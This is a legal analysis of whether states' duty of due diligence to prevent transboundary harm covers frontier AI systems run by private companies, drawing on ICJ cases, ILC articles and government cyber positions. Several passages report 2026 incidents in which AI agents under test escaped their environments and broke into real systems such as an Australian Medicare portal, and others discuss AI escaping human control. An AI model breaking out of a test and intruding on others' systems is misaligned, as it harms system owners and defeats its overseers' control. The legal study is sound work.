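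The first consideration is the degree of danger, which the court judges by the probability and severity of harm together. The greater the danger, the more a state must do. The ILC used the same combination to decide whether its articles apply at all, so the degree of danger affects both whether the duty covers an activity and how much care the duty requires.

Strong scientific evidence that harm is likely also makes the standard more demanding, and new evidence can raise it further. Due diligence includes actively seeking the information needed to judge the risk, so a state cannot protect itself by failing to look for it. A state also cannot wait for certainty before acting. The court agreed with an earlier ruling of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

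The ILC found the element of knowledge difficult. Pemmaraju recounts that developing countries had in mind the Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from a chemical plant in India controlled by a US multinational. They argued that a host government may have no real means of knowing what such a plant can do. A 1989 draft would have made the state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the risk. A later draft presumed that the state had such knowledge or means unless evidence showed otherwise, and many developing countries objected.

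Under the climate opinion, the standard a state must meet depends partly on its capacity. A rich state with strong institutions must do more than a poor one, and the standard rises as a state develops. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a breach. But limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state from the duty altogether.

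The court also expects states to use available technology that would reduce the risk, though the cost may affect what is reasonable for a particular state. The regime set by the Trail Smelter tribunal had already allowed for changes as methods of controlling fumes improved. International standards count too, including some that are not binding, so a technical code that began as voluntary can become part of what a court expects of a careful government.

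These factors can conflict. If a poor state hosts a foreign company's very dangerous plant, the danger raises the standard and the state's limited capacity lowers it, and the opinion gives no formula for combining the two. The court says only that the assessment must be objective, which at least prevents a state from judging its own diligence. Most of the factors would probably make the standard strict for a frontier state, because it is likely to be rich and technically advanced, and its companies know more about the risks than anyone else.

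### How far does the climate opinion go?

In its advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ described the standard of diligence as "stringent" and required a heightened degree of vigilance. According to the American Society of International Law, this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May notes that they are highly persuasive.

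The court gave particular reasons for using the word "stringent", so it should not be applied automatically to other dangers. The climate risk was "indisputably established", urgent and common to all states, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had set out the science in detail. A state that wanted equally strict treatment for a technology would have to show that the danger was comparable and the evidence good. The rest of the reasoning applies more easily to other dangers, because the court presented it as the ordinary law of prevention.

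The requirements concerning private companies are the most useful here. A state must regulate the dangerous activity through laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must keep them working. For greenhouse gases, the court said expressly that the rules must cover both public and private operators and be supported by effective monitoring. A government that passed a good law but never inspected anyone would not meet these requirements.

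The court also held that the duty applies even when harm comes from the combined acts of many states and companies, and even if it is hard to tell how much each contributed. It rejected some states' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another, and so could not apply to emissions that mix in the atmosphere. According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each state whose breach has caused climate harm, and none of those states can avoid reparation by blaming the others. If the same reasoning applied to a model trained in one country and run in another, each government would be responsible for its own oversight.

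The opinion is weaker on procedure. It confirms that due diligence can include impact assessment, notification and consultation in good faith. But it lets each state decide in its own law what an assessment must contain, and it requires notification only when necessary to determine how to prevent the risk. This leaves a government some room to argue that it need not tell other states about a project.

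### Does anyone enforce it?

Judging by much of the record, courts and conferences repeat this rule far more often than anyone enforces it. The Stockholm and Rio declarations were not binding, and the advisory opinions of 1996 and 2025 ordered no state to do anything. After Corfu Channel, the ICJ awarded Britain £843,947, which Albania refused for more than forty years to pay. In Pulp Mills, the court declared that Uruguay had breached its obligations, but the mill kept operating. Van de Kerkhof, citing the legal scholar John Knox, writes that the Trail Smelter procedure remains the only one of its kind for a private dispute over cross-border environmental damage.

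Miller, a strong supporter of the rule, argues in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023) that it reaches beyond the environment and could apply to China's handling of the first COVID-19 outbreak. But Miller also concedes that international law is mostly "self-enforcing", because usually no independent authority can take up a breach and states are free to disregard their own legal interests.

Brunnée and Schrijver also report "little concrete State practice", but they are referring to harm to areas beyond national jurisdiction, where one would expect the least practice because no single state is the obvious victim. Their remark is not a finding about harm between neighbours.

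States also have reasons to stay silent other than doubts about the rule. A government that sues may later be a defendant itself. Van de Kerkhof notes that the United States was cautious in the Trail dispute partly because it had similar industry at Detroit, Buffalo and Niagara Falls. Many disputes also end in negotiation. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the ILC's work on the subject, observed that states more often reach agreement by "simply setting aside" the question of their legal rights (quoted in Pemmaraju). The rule may strengthen the victim's position in such talks, but it is hard to tell by how much from settlements that avoid the law.

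The sceptic is largely right about courts but probably wrong to conclude that the rule has no effect. Governments have built notification and impact assessment into their treaties. At the ICJ, they generally argue about whether the rule applies or whether they have complied with it, and participants in the climate proceedings generally agreed that it exists.

The Trail Smelter case suggests what more effective enforcement needs. The smelter's emissions fell after the recommendations of 1931 and then rose again. Under the tribunal's supervision, three years passed without damage. The supervision was not the only reason, because the company had installed new equipment in 1936 and 1937, and the tribunal found no proof of crop damage in 1937, before the trial period began. But by then the United States had much that the no-harm principle alone would not have provided: Canada's acceptance of responsibility,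 a tribunal with power to decide, gas recorders on both sides of the border and, from 1941, a right to inspect the plant.

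## Does the duty to prevent harm cover AI systems run by private companies?

The main doubts about whether the duty covers these systems concern the kind of harm they do, which so far has mostly been to data and online services, and how much a government can know about systems it does not run. Private ownership is a smaller difficulty, because the smelter at Trail was private too, and the ICJ has said that states must regulate private operators as well as public ones. The duty probably covers an accident as serious as the three-day hospital outage, but probably not the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which did too little damage.

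### Harm to data and services

The ILC's prevention articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The reason for this limit is unrelated to computers. According to its commentary, the ILC wanted to leave out harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The articles therefore don't cover a central bank's decision to raise interest rates, even if it hurts a neighbouring economy.

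Some AI accidents would meet the condition anyway because their consequences are physical. For example, the agent that disables state B's hospitals might also stop their laboratory equipment, and patients might die waiting for treatment. State A could object that something physical, such as fumes, has to cross the border, and that the agent sent only data. The objection seems weak when the data stopped machines and people died, but the ILC had factories and dams in mind, and no international court has settled the question for software.

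The ILC's articles are harder to apply to copied files and deleted records. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of governments' published positions, includes two that go further than the ILC. Costa Rica holds that the duty to prevent transboundary harm extends to "non-physical harms to persons, property or the environment". Norway applies it to hazardous activities of any kind, including cyber operations. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) found that more than 25 states consider diligence binding online, but that only these two relied on the principle of transboundary harm. It also expresses doubt that the rule in Trail Smelter applies to computer networks.

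*Duties Owed* (Walton, 2017) makes the boldest argument for covering intangible harm. It discusses state-sponsored cyber attacks too weak to count as a use of force or a prohibited intervention, such as the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers. The US government blamed North Korea, but lawyers struggled to say which rule North Korea had broken. Walton proposes basing the claim on the harm itself. The victim would have to show damage worse than states normally tolerate and a sufficiently close causal link between the activity and the damage. The damage could be intangible, and the link would not have to be physical.

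This would suit accidents well, but Walton's cases involve state-sponsored attacks, and a private company's mistake is further removed from the state. The argument also depends on liability without a wrongful act, which governments resisted at the ILC. It is better read as a proposal for how the law could develop. Walton's later paper with Koh, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

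B can also rely on the rule in Corfu Channel, under which a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, separate this rule from the no-harm principle. The acts it covers need not cause physical damage, so disrupting another country's financial services could be enough.

This second route applies only if A knew, or was in a position to know, what was happening, and the act was contrary to B's rights. Trivial harm may not count as a violation of those rights. Coco and de Souza Dias give the example of briefly defacing a non-essential government website, and they report that some lawyers would also exclude merely copying or corrupting data.

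### Binding law or voluntary norm?

Governments disagree about whether the Corfu Channel duty binds them online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but it listed this as a voluntary norm of responsible behaviour. Many governments have since said that it is also law. Others have declined to, including the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies. The positions below come from CCDCOE.

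| Government or body | Is the duty binding online? | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes | "a customary obligation for States" |
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | "an obligation in its own right" |
| Germany (2021) | Yes | "applicable to the cyber context as well" |
| Japan (2021) | Yes | "States have a due diligence obligation regarding cyber operations" |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | "an obligation of conduct, not an obligation of result" |
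| China (2021) | Not stated | "No State shall knowingly allow its territory" to serve such activities |
| Canada (2022) | Undecided | "continues to study this matter" |
| New Zealand (2020) | Unconvinced | "not yet convinced" that such a rule has formed |
| Israel (2020) | No | not "a binding rule of international law in the cyber context" |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No | "not yet State practice sufficient" for a specific rule |
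| United States (2021) | No | "has not identified the State practice and opinio juris" for a general duty |

The sceptics have a reasonable case that *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, is missing here. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* points out that Albania conceded the general duty in Corfu Channel, so the parties never argued about it. In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the ICJ expressly left open whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from breaking international law. On this view, due diligence is only a standard of care, and the victim must first identify an obligation to which it applies.

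Coco and de Souza Dias, whose research the Japanese government funded, presume instead that international law applies to a new technology unless states agree to exclude it. They therefore see no need to prove that a special cyber rule exists. Just Security takes the same approach to AI, describing how general rules come to cover new developments through "evolutionary interpretation".

Supporters also rely on the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), in which a group of experts set out how they thought international law applies to cyber operations. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or infrastructure under its control, to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take reasonable measures to end such an operation. The manual is influential but does not bind any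 state, and its experts conceded that both the threshold of harm and the exact measures required were unsettled.

Israel's objection is that in environmental law the state usually controls or oversees the harmful activity, as when it regulates a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is "mostly private and decentralized". That describes hackers and botnets fairly well, but a handful of large companies with known addresses develop frontier AI, using data centres that governments can find and inspect. These companies are much more like the power plant, so Israel's reasoning would support a duty to supervise them. It would offer less support for a duty covering the thousands of small firms that run agents for their own purposes.

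Self-interest probably explains part of the disagreement. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in the related debate on sovereignty, where a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but restricts its own operations abroad. A government may also speak differently about responsibility when its own country is the victim. After a ransomware attack hit Colonial Pipeline, a US oil pipeline company, in May 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind it. But he said the hackers were in Russia and its authorities had "some responsibility to deal with this". In the same year, the United States denied that any general legal duty had been established.

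The two statements are not strictly inconsistent, since Biden did not say the responsibility was legal. The United States also accepts that a state "must take reasonable steps" once someone notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. A forgoing state could hold the United States to that without proving that the duty to prevent harm is customary law.

### What does the government have to know?

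However, a duty that begins with notification may come too late for an AI accident. It works best against continuing harm, such as attacks by a ransomware gang that carries on until somebody stops it. An agent under test can break into a system and finish its task the same day. The Medicare intrusion had already ended when Australia learned of it. The edits to the German wiki continued for weeks, but its moderator did not know whose agents were making them, and so could not have told Germany which government to notify.

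The Tallinn experts' version of the duty has the same weakness, because they thought it did not extend to prevention. They did accept constructive knowledge, meaning that a state is responsible if it should have known of the operation but did not. The Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland agree, but New Zealand thinks any binding duty should require actual knowledge. In Norway's example, a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than for missing something sophisticated and new.

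The developer of a frontier AI system will usually learn of an accident before the government does. The law does not attribute a private company's knowledge or conduct to the government, so a government that had heard nothing from the company could truthfully tell state B that it had been unaware of the accident.

That answer works better under Corfu Channel than under the no-harm principle. The no-harm principle concerns whether the government knew of the risk, and under the climate opinion, a careful state should seek out the information it needs. A government that chose not to order developers to report accidents would have a poor excuse for its ignorance. Ireland partly supports this view in its cyber position. It thinks a state aware of an identifiable risk must take reasonable preventive measures, although its example is of people who intend to do harm.

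Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues that a duty to monitor networks is the most important step in preventing cyber harm. Most governments that have addressed the point reject a general duty to monitor, including Austria, the Czech Republic, New Zealand and Norway, even though three of these four accept that diligence is binding. One reason is the amount of traffic. Another, which *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* stresses, is that an authoritarian government could use such a duty as a pretext for watching its citizens. Okwori recognises the privacy problem but leaves it for another occasion.

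Both objections are much weaker if the duty applies only to frontier developers. A government could require these developers to monitor their own agents during tests and keep the logs, without reading anyone's email. This monitoring was missing in most of the 2026 incidents. Privacy would become a problem again once agents worked for customers, because the logs would then contain the customers' messages and files.

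### Can an accident violate sovereignty?

B's sovereignty is the right most likely to be at stake under the Corfu Channel rule. A private company cannot violate it directly, because the duty to respect sovereignty binds only states. The Tallinn experts addressed this by asking whether the act would have been unlawful if the host state had done it. B would therefore have to ask whether an unintended intrusion would have violated its sovereignty if one of A's ministries had run the hospital agent.

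In 2018 the British Attorney General denied that international law contains any specific rule against violating sovereignty through computer networks. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, found no other state that had publicly taken this position, although the US Defense Department's chief lawyer had expressed some sympathy with it. Austria, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland all treat sovereignty as a rule of international law, which Schmitt considers the more defensible view.

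These states do not all set the same threshold for a violation of sovereignty. Germany holds, in the excerpt published by the Cyber Policy Portal, that a state's cyber operation violates sovereignty if it leads to physical effects and harm in another state's territory. According to Chatham House, France considers that any unauthorised intrusion by a state into French systems may be a violation. The hospital outage could qualify on either view if it damaged equipment or injured patients. An intrusion by an agent that only copied files would probably qualify only on the French view.

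It is less clear whether a state must intend to interfere with another's sovereignty to breach its obligation to respect it. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, van Benthem considers an AI model that a state uses for its own defence. Without its deployers' knowledge, the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. If the rule required intent, the victim state would have no complaint about the intrusion itself, however much damage it did.

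Marques, in the International Law Blog article on causation, argues that responsibility in such cases should depend on effects, causation and what the state could reasonably have foreseen, rather than on intent. The reasons for a machine-learning system's behaviour can be impossible to reconstruct, so a test of intent may require information that does not exist. Marques gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly designed for particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. Marques considers that kind of spread foreseeable, and would treat predictable harm from a poorly tested AI system in the same way.

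Much of this argument draws on the law on the use of force, so it applies to sovereignty only by analogy. But it fits the general law, which requires intent only where the particular obligation does, and Germany's test also depends on effects. B would probably not need to prove that anyone meant to enter its hospitals. No international court has yet decided such a case.

### What a careful government would require

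If the duty does apply, a court would ask what a reasonable government in A's position would have done. Coco and de Souza Dias propose measures against cyber harm in general, including laws against the most serious kinds, a requirement that companies report incidents, the technical means to trace and stop an operation, and a central body to coordinate the response. For AI agents, Just Security recommends rigorous testing before and after deployment, systems that detect failures, and limits on what an agent can do.

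The 2026 incidents suggest more specific requirements. Before a test, someone should check that the supposedly closed environment is closed. Someone should watch the agents while they run and be able to stop them. After an accident at one company, the others should search their own records. A rich state could afford all of this, and most of the cost would fall on the companies.

At the federal level, the United States has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

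Binding rules come from individual US states. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A safety framework is the developer's own account of how it assesses and controls the most serious risks. Illinois has gone further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

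In a claim under international law, the United States could rely on all three statutes, because the acts of every level of government count as its own. B would answer that the statutes target much larger disasters. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI agent could shut down several foreign hospitals without reaching either threshold.

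The Accord could help either side. It shows that Washington has taken the danger seriously, but the ICJ expects regulation with an enforcement mechanism, which a voluntary promise lacks. The Accord also makes it difficult for Washington to argue later that outside audits or internal safety teams were impractical, since six companies have agreed to have them within weeks.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to what the court described. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But it only requires developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so a developer could meet that requirement without considering what its model might do in Kenya.

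China's 2023 measures on generative AI also have a domestic focus. They require public-facing services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. They do not apply to an organisation that develops the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an agent that is still being tested or is sold only abroad. For a foreign victim, both sets of rules are evidence that the government can regulate AI companies, but only weak evidence that it has tried to protect other countries.

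Diligence could also include making developers pay for the damage they cause, since a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers. International law does not clearly require a state to close these gaps, but the gaps weaken any claim that domestic law already makes companies careful.

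### The Australian case

If Australia had accused the United States of failing in its duty to prevent harm involving the Medicare portal, the source of the harm would have been easy to establish because a US company controlled the agent.

It would have been much harder to show that the US government knew of the breach. There is no public evidence that it knew before Australia did. Australia's own published position would not have helped. Australia expects a state to act if it "is aware of an internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory and is able to end it. US lawyers could have replied that the government was not aware of the breach, that a private company's accident was not an internationally wrongful act, and that by September there was nothing to end.

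Australia would therefore have had to argue that the United States should have foreseen the danger. This was arguable on 19 June, the day of the breach. Specialists had been warning about agents escaping control, and Just Security had listed loss of control among the risks of agents that can act online. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened a month later, and neither the German wiki nor Anthropic's January incident was public yet.

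By early August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that agents under test had broken into real systems. From then on, a careful government had good reason to make every developer search its records and report what it found. The search need not have taken long, since Anthropic had found its first three incidents within days. Australia would therefore have had a stronger complaint about the weeks of silence after 12 August, when OpenAI already knew. That complaint also has a weakness, because there is no sign that anyone exploited the portal during those weeks.

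The United States could have required live monitoring of test agents and prompt notice to victims. If it had argued that California already regulated OpenAI, Australia could have pointed out that an intrusion of this size is far smaller than the catastrophes the Californian statute describes.

The claim would most likely have failed on the seriousness of the harm. The slight damage on record falls well short of the "serious adverse consequences" in the Tallinn Manual. Denmark's version of the duty excludes "inconveniences or minor disruptions", a description that fits the breach fairly well. Australia could still have argued, as France might, that entering a government server violates sovereignty whatever the damage, but the agent did not stop Medicare from doing anything.

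Van Benthem describes the incidents so far as matters between companies, or between companies and governments, and Australia handled this one the same way. More damage would have made it a matter between states. If the agent had corrupted Medicare's payment records so that nobody could claim for a month, the harm would have been serious and would have interfered with a function of government. The United States could still have argued that in June it had no particular reason to expect such harm, but a frontier state facing the same claim in 2027 would find that argument very hard to make.

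### Open models and foreign servers

In the Australian case, one company developed the model and controlled the agent. With an open-weight model, these can be different parties, because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and run the model. Suppose a company in A releases such a model, a customer in D runs it as an agent on rented servers in C, and the agent disables the hospitals in B.

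A cannot recall the copies or shut the agent down, so its duty would have to apply mainly before the release, when it could have required an assessment of what the model might do in other people's hands, including with the safeguards removed. B would struggle to show a lack of care if A had required a proper assessment and the result was reassuring, but would have a much better case if A had no procedure for such releases.

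C is best placed to stop the agent. The Netherlands holds that it may ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, whether or not any state is responsible for the attack. Norway agrees that it makes no difference whether the person behind the operation is in the country or using its servers from abroad. On this view, C must act once it knows, or should know, what is happening, but only as far as its capacity allows. The African Union adds that developing countries may lack the expertise and asks others to cooperate with them.

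D has jurisdiction over the customer but may never have heard of the agent. A, C and D would each be responsible only for their own failures, and B could find that none of them had failed, because A had assessed the model, C had acted within an hour of being told, and D had no reason to suspect anything.

A forgoing state may not always be B, because it can still host data centres for the companies that continue to develop frontier AI. If a company's agent running in one of those data centres harmed a third country, the Dutch and Norwegian positions would make the host answerable for any failure to stop it, even though the host might understand the system less well than anyone else involved. The frontier state might share the duty because it would still have jurisdiction over the company, but the published positions do not explain how the two states would divide it. A host country would want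 the assurance to make the frontier state answerable for its companies' agents wherever they run.

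## Can a state claim for a risk that has not yet caused harm?

Australia's claim over the Medicare portal would probably have failed because the agent did so little damage. A forgoing state may want to complain before an accident happens, when it would have no damage at all to show a court.

The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) do not generally require damage for a state to be responsible. But under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event "when the event occurs". If a state with a duty to prevent floods neglected a dam for ten years, it would not breach that duty until the dam burst, however dangerous the dam had been before then.

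In 1978 Roberto Ago, who led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, proposed an article under which a state did not breach a duty to prevent an event unless the event happened. The Commission later deleted that article but kept the rule on timing.

A state that wants to claim before harm occurs therefore needs to rely on a different duty. During the debate on Ago's proposal, recorded in the International Law Commission's *1477th Meeting* (1978), Commission member Díaz González pointed out that a state has to assess the risks before it can prevent anything. If the law separately requires that assessment, a state breaches the requirement as soon as it starts work without one. Likewise, a state that has a duty to notify and consult a neighbour beforehand breaches it by starting work without doing so.

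Article 14(3)'s effect on the no-harm principle itself is less clear. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015), the ICJ judge emphasised that the obligation is one of due diligence, which suggests that carelessness could be a breach in itself. The judgment that the opinion accompanies gives less support to this reading.

### Costa Rica's border road

Around the end of 2010, Costa Rica began building a road nearly 160 kilometres long close to its border with Nicaragua. The road follows the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for 108 kilometres and in places comes within five metres of the bank. Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river and that Costa Rica had never assessed the danger.

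Nicaragua won its claim that Costa Rica had failed to carry out an environmental impact assessment. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) holds that a state must find out whether a project risks significant harm across the border before starting it. If the project does, the state must carry out a full environmental impact assessment. Costa Rica said its preliminary assessment had found no such risk, but it produced no evidence of that assessment.

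The court then judged for itself the risk as it stood at the end of 2010. It considered the size of the project, the steep and newly cleared ground, the chance of hurricanes and the protected wetlands nearby, and concluded that the road had carried a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica's later studies did not help its case, because they examined damage from stretches already built. The most important one came about three years into construction.

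Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency. Nicaragua had occupied a piece of disputed territory, and Costa Rica wanted the road to supply its police posts and evacuate the area if fighting broke out. The court held that an exemption in Costa Rican law could not remove an international duty. It also found no emergency that justified skipping the assessment, since the road would take years to finish and reached only part of the area. A state developing frontier AI that skipped an assessment because a rival was catching up would probably make a similar plea, and a training programme lasting many months would weaken that plea in the same way. But the court left open whether a genuine emergency could ever excuse a state from doing an assessment.

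Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm. Its main expert estimated that the road added 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment to the river a year, while Costa Rica estimated 75,000. Even the highest estimate was no more than 2% of the sediment the river already carried. The court rejected Nicaragua's argument that any measurable harm was significant.

During the hearings, Nicaragua changed part of its case from actual harm to the risk of harm, warning, for example, that lorries might spill toxic chemicals into the river. The court called the argument about spills speculative and said it failed "to show any harm". It then dismissed the whole claim that Costa Rica had broken its duty to prevent harm, because Nicaragua had not proved any significant damage. This outcome fits Article 14(3) fairly well, although the court did not base its decision on that rule.

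The court gave Nicaragua only a slight remedy. It declared unanimously that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess, and treated that declaration as sufficient satisfaction. It refused to award compensation or to make Costa Rica restore the land. It also refused to order Costa Rica to carry out assessments in future, because it presumed that Costa Rica would obey the law. But Costa Rica accepted that it must assess any further works that carried such a risk, and Nicaragua could rely on that later.

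The judgment also leaves a gap in the duty to warn. Under the court's approach, a state must notify and consult its neighbour if the assessment confirms a significant risk. Costa Rica had made no proper assessment, so the court saw no need to examine whether it should have notified Nicaragua. A state that never assesses a risk may therefore avoid a ruling on its failure to warn. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), maintains that states can breach the procedural duties without breaching the duty to prevent harm, but finds that the court's decisions make this less straightforward than it seemed.

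### France's nuclear tests

In 1973, long before the road case, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ, mainly to stop further nuclear tests in the atmosphere above French Polynesia. Some fallout had already reached both countries, so their claims were not about risk alone, but France maintained that the amounts were negligible.

In June 1973 the court granted provisional measures, which are interim orders to protect the parties' rights until it decides a case. It told France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and kept testing that summer and the next.

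During 1974 the French president and several ministers said publicly that that year's atmospheric tests would be France's last. In December the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France. A state that makes a public declaration and intends to be bound by it must do what it declared, even if no other state has accepted the promise or given anything in return. Since France now had a duty to stop, the court found nothing left to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests were lawful or how much risk one state may impose on another.

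The court had allowed the two countries to come back if the basis of its judgment was affected. New Zealand did so in 1995, when France announced a new series of tests, this time underground. It argued that radioactive material could leak into the sea and that France should have assessed the danger first. The court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

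Judge Weeramantry, one of the dissenters, thought that a state causing a danger of irreversible damage should have to prove that its activity is safe. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), his reason was that this state may hold most of the information. AI developers hold most of the information about their systems today, but the ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills.

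For a forgoing state, the French promise did more than the court's interim order, but its wording limited what it covered. France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, so the promise did not cover underground tests at a Pacific atoll. Similarly, a promise about AI products on the market would not cover an agent that escapes from a test.

### A dam on the Danube and a plant on the Irish Sea

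In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary cited the risk of future harm to excuse its own conduct rather than to make a claim. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on its part, which it later abandoned, because it feared harm to Budapest's drinking water and the river's wildlife. It pleaded necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

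The ICJ rejected the plea in 1997. It accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but held that a danger must be more than a possibility. In the court's view, a danger far in the future can still be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The dangers Hungary feared were uncertain, and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

This test would matter to a forgoing state that broke a treaty to protect itself, for instance by seizing a foreign AI company's data centre in breach of an investment agreement. The state would have to show that disaster was certain unless it acted. Even the people most worried about AI rarely claim that disaster is certain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not call it highly probable.

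Ireland had somewhat more success in the MOX Plant case of 2001. Britain was about to start up a factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to postpone the start until an arbitral tribunal could hear its case. The Tribunal refused because it saw no urgency in the short time before the arbitrators could meet. Britain had stated that the plant would not lead to extra shipments of nuclear material by sea during that period.

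Instead, the tribunal ordered both governments to exchange information about the risks, monitor them and work out measures against pollution, because "prudence and caution" required them to cooperate. Ireland could not stop the plant, but it obtained a binding order for information and talks without proving that the plant had harmed anyone. A forgoing state would value a similar order highly, though Ireland could rely on a treaty on the sea that gave the tribunal power to act.

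### A small chance of a very large disaster

The danger in these cases was familiar, but some of the worst AI accidents that people fear have never happened and may be very unlikely. The definition of risk in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) matters here because it covers a small chance of disaster as well as a high chance of significant harm.

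Suppose two companies in state A run AI agents. One company's agents have a 50% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage to businesses in state B. The other company's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bringing down B's power grid and payment networks, at a cost of $100 billion. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is the same:

- 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million a year
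- 0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

Both activities would probably meet the definition. An activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20 million loss, an expected loss of $2,000, would not. The ILC excluded activities with a very low probability of merely significant harm, because otherwise almost any activity would qualify.

The two risks have the same expected harm, but B would find the risk of a power grid collapse much harder to prove. After ten years, B would probably have suffered about five of the $20 million accidents and would know a good deal about them. It would learn almost nothing from ten years without a grid collapse. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of no collapse in ten years is 99.9%, and if the risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 99%. B would have to argue from tests, theory and near misses. A claim made in advance is most valuable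 for this kind of risk, because few companies could pay $100 billion afterwards, but B would also have the least evidence to support it.

The International Law Commission's commentary on the definition gives B some help. The Commission judges risk by what a "properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known, so A could not defend itself by saying that its companies had underestimated the danger. An activity that was safe at first can also come within the articles later if circumstances change, as when an earthquake weakens a reservoir, or if new knowledge reveals a flaw. By that reasoning, the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 changed the legal position of similar tests elsewhere.

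Another of the commentary's examples resembles the difference between an AI attack and an AI accident. A state that stockpiles weapons does not create a risk in this sense merely because someone might decide to use them. But the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident is covered.

### Does the risk of extinction create a duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues apply the law to the most extreme case, an AI system that escapes human control and destroys humanity. They argue that states already have a duty to reduce this risk, even though nobody knows how large it is.

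The article's argument begins with the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law, but treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also use it to protect human health. The article concludes that it is now a general principle of international law and covers dangerous technologies such as AI.

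The article also discusses the right to life, which binds states under human rights treaties and customary international law. This right forbids governments to kill people and requires them to protect people from threats, including those from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the main treaties, has said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away.

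If both steps are sound, a frontier state must study the risk of losing control of AI and regulate the companies that create that risk, through licensing and supervision. The right to life is the more useful step here because a government could breach its duty to protect life before any disaster, which avoids the difficulty with Article 14(3).

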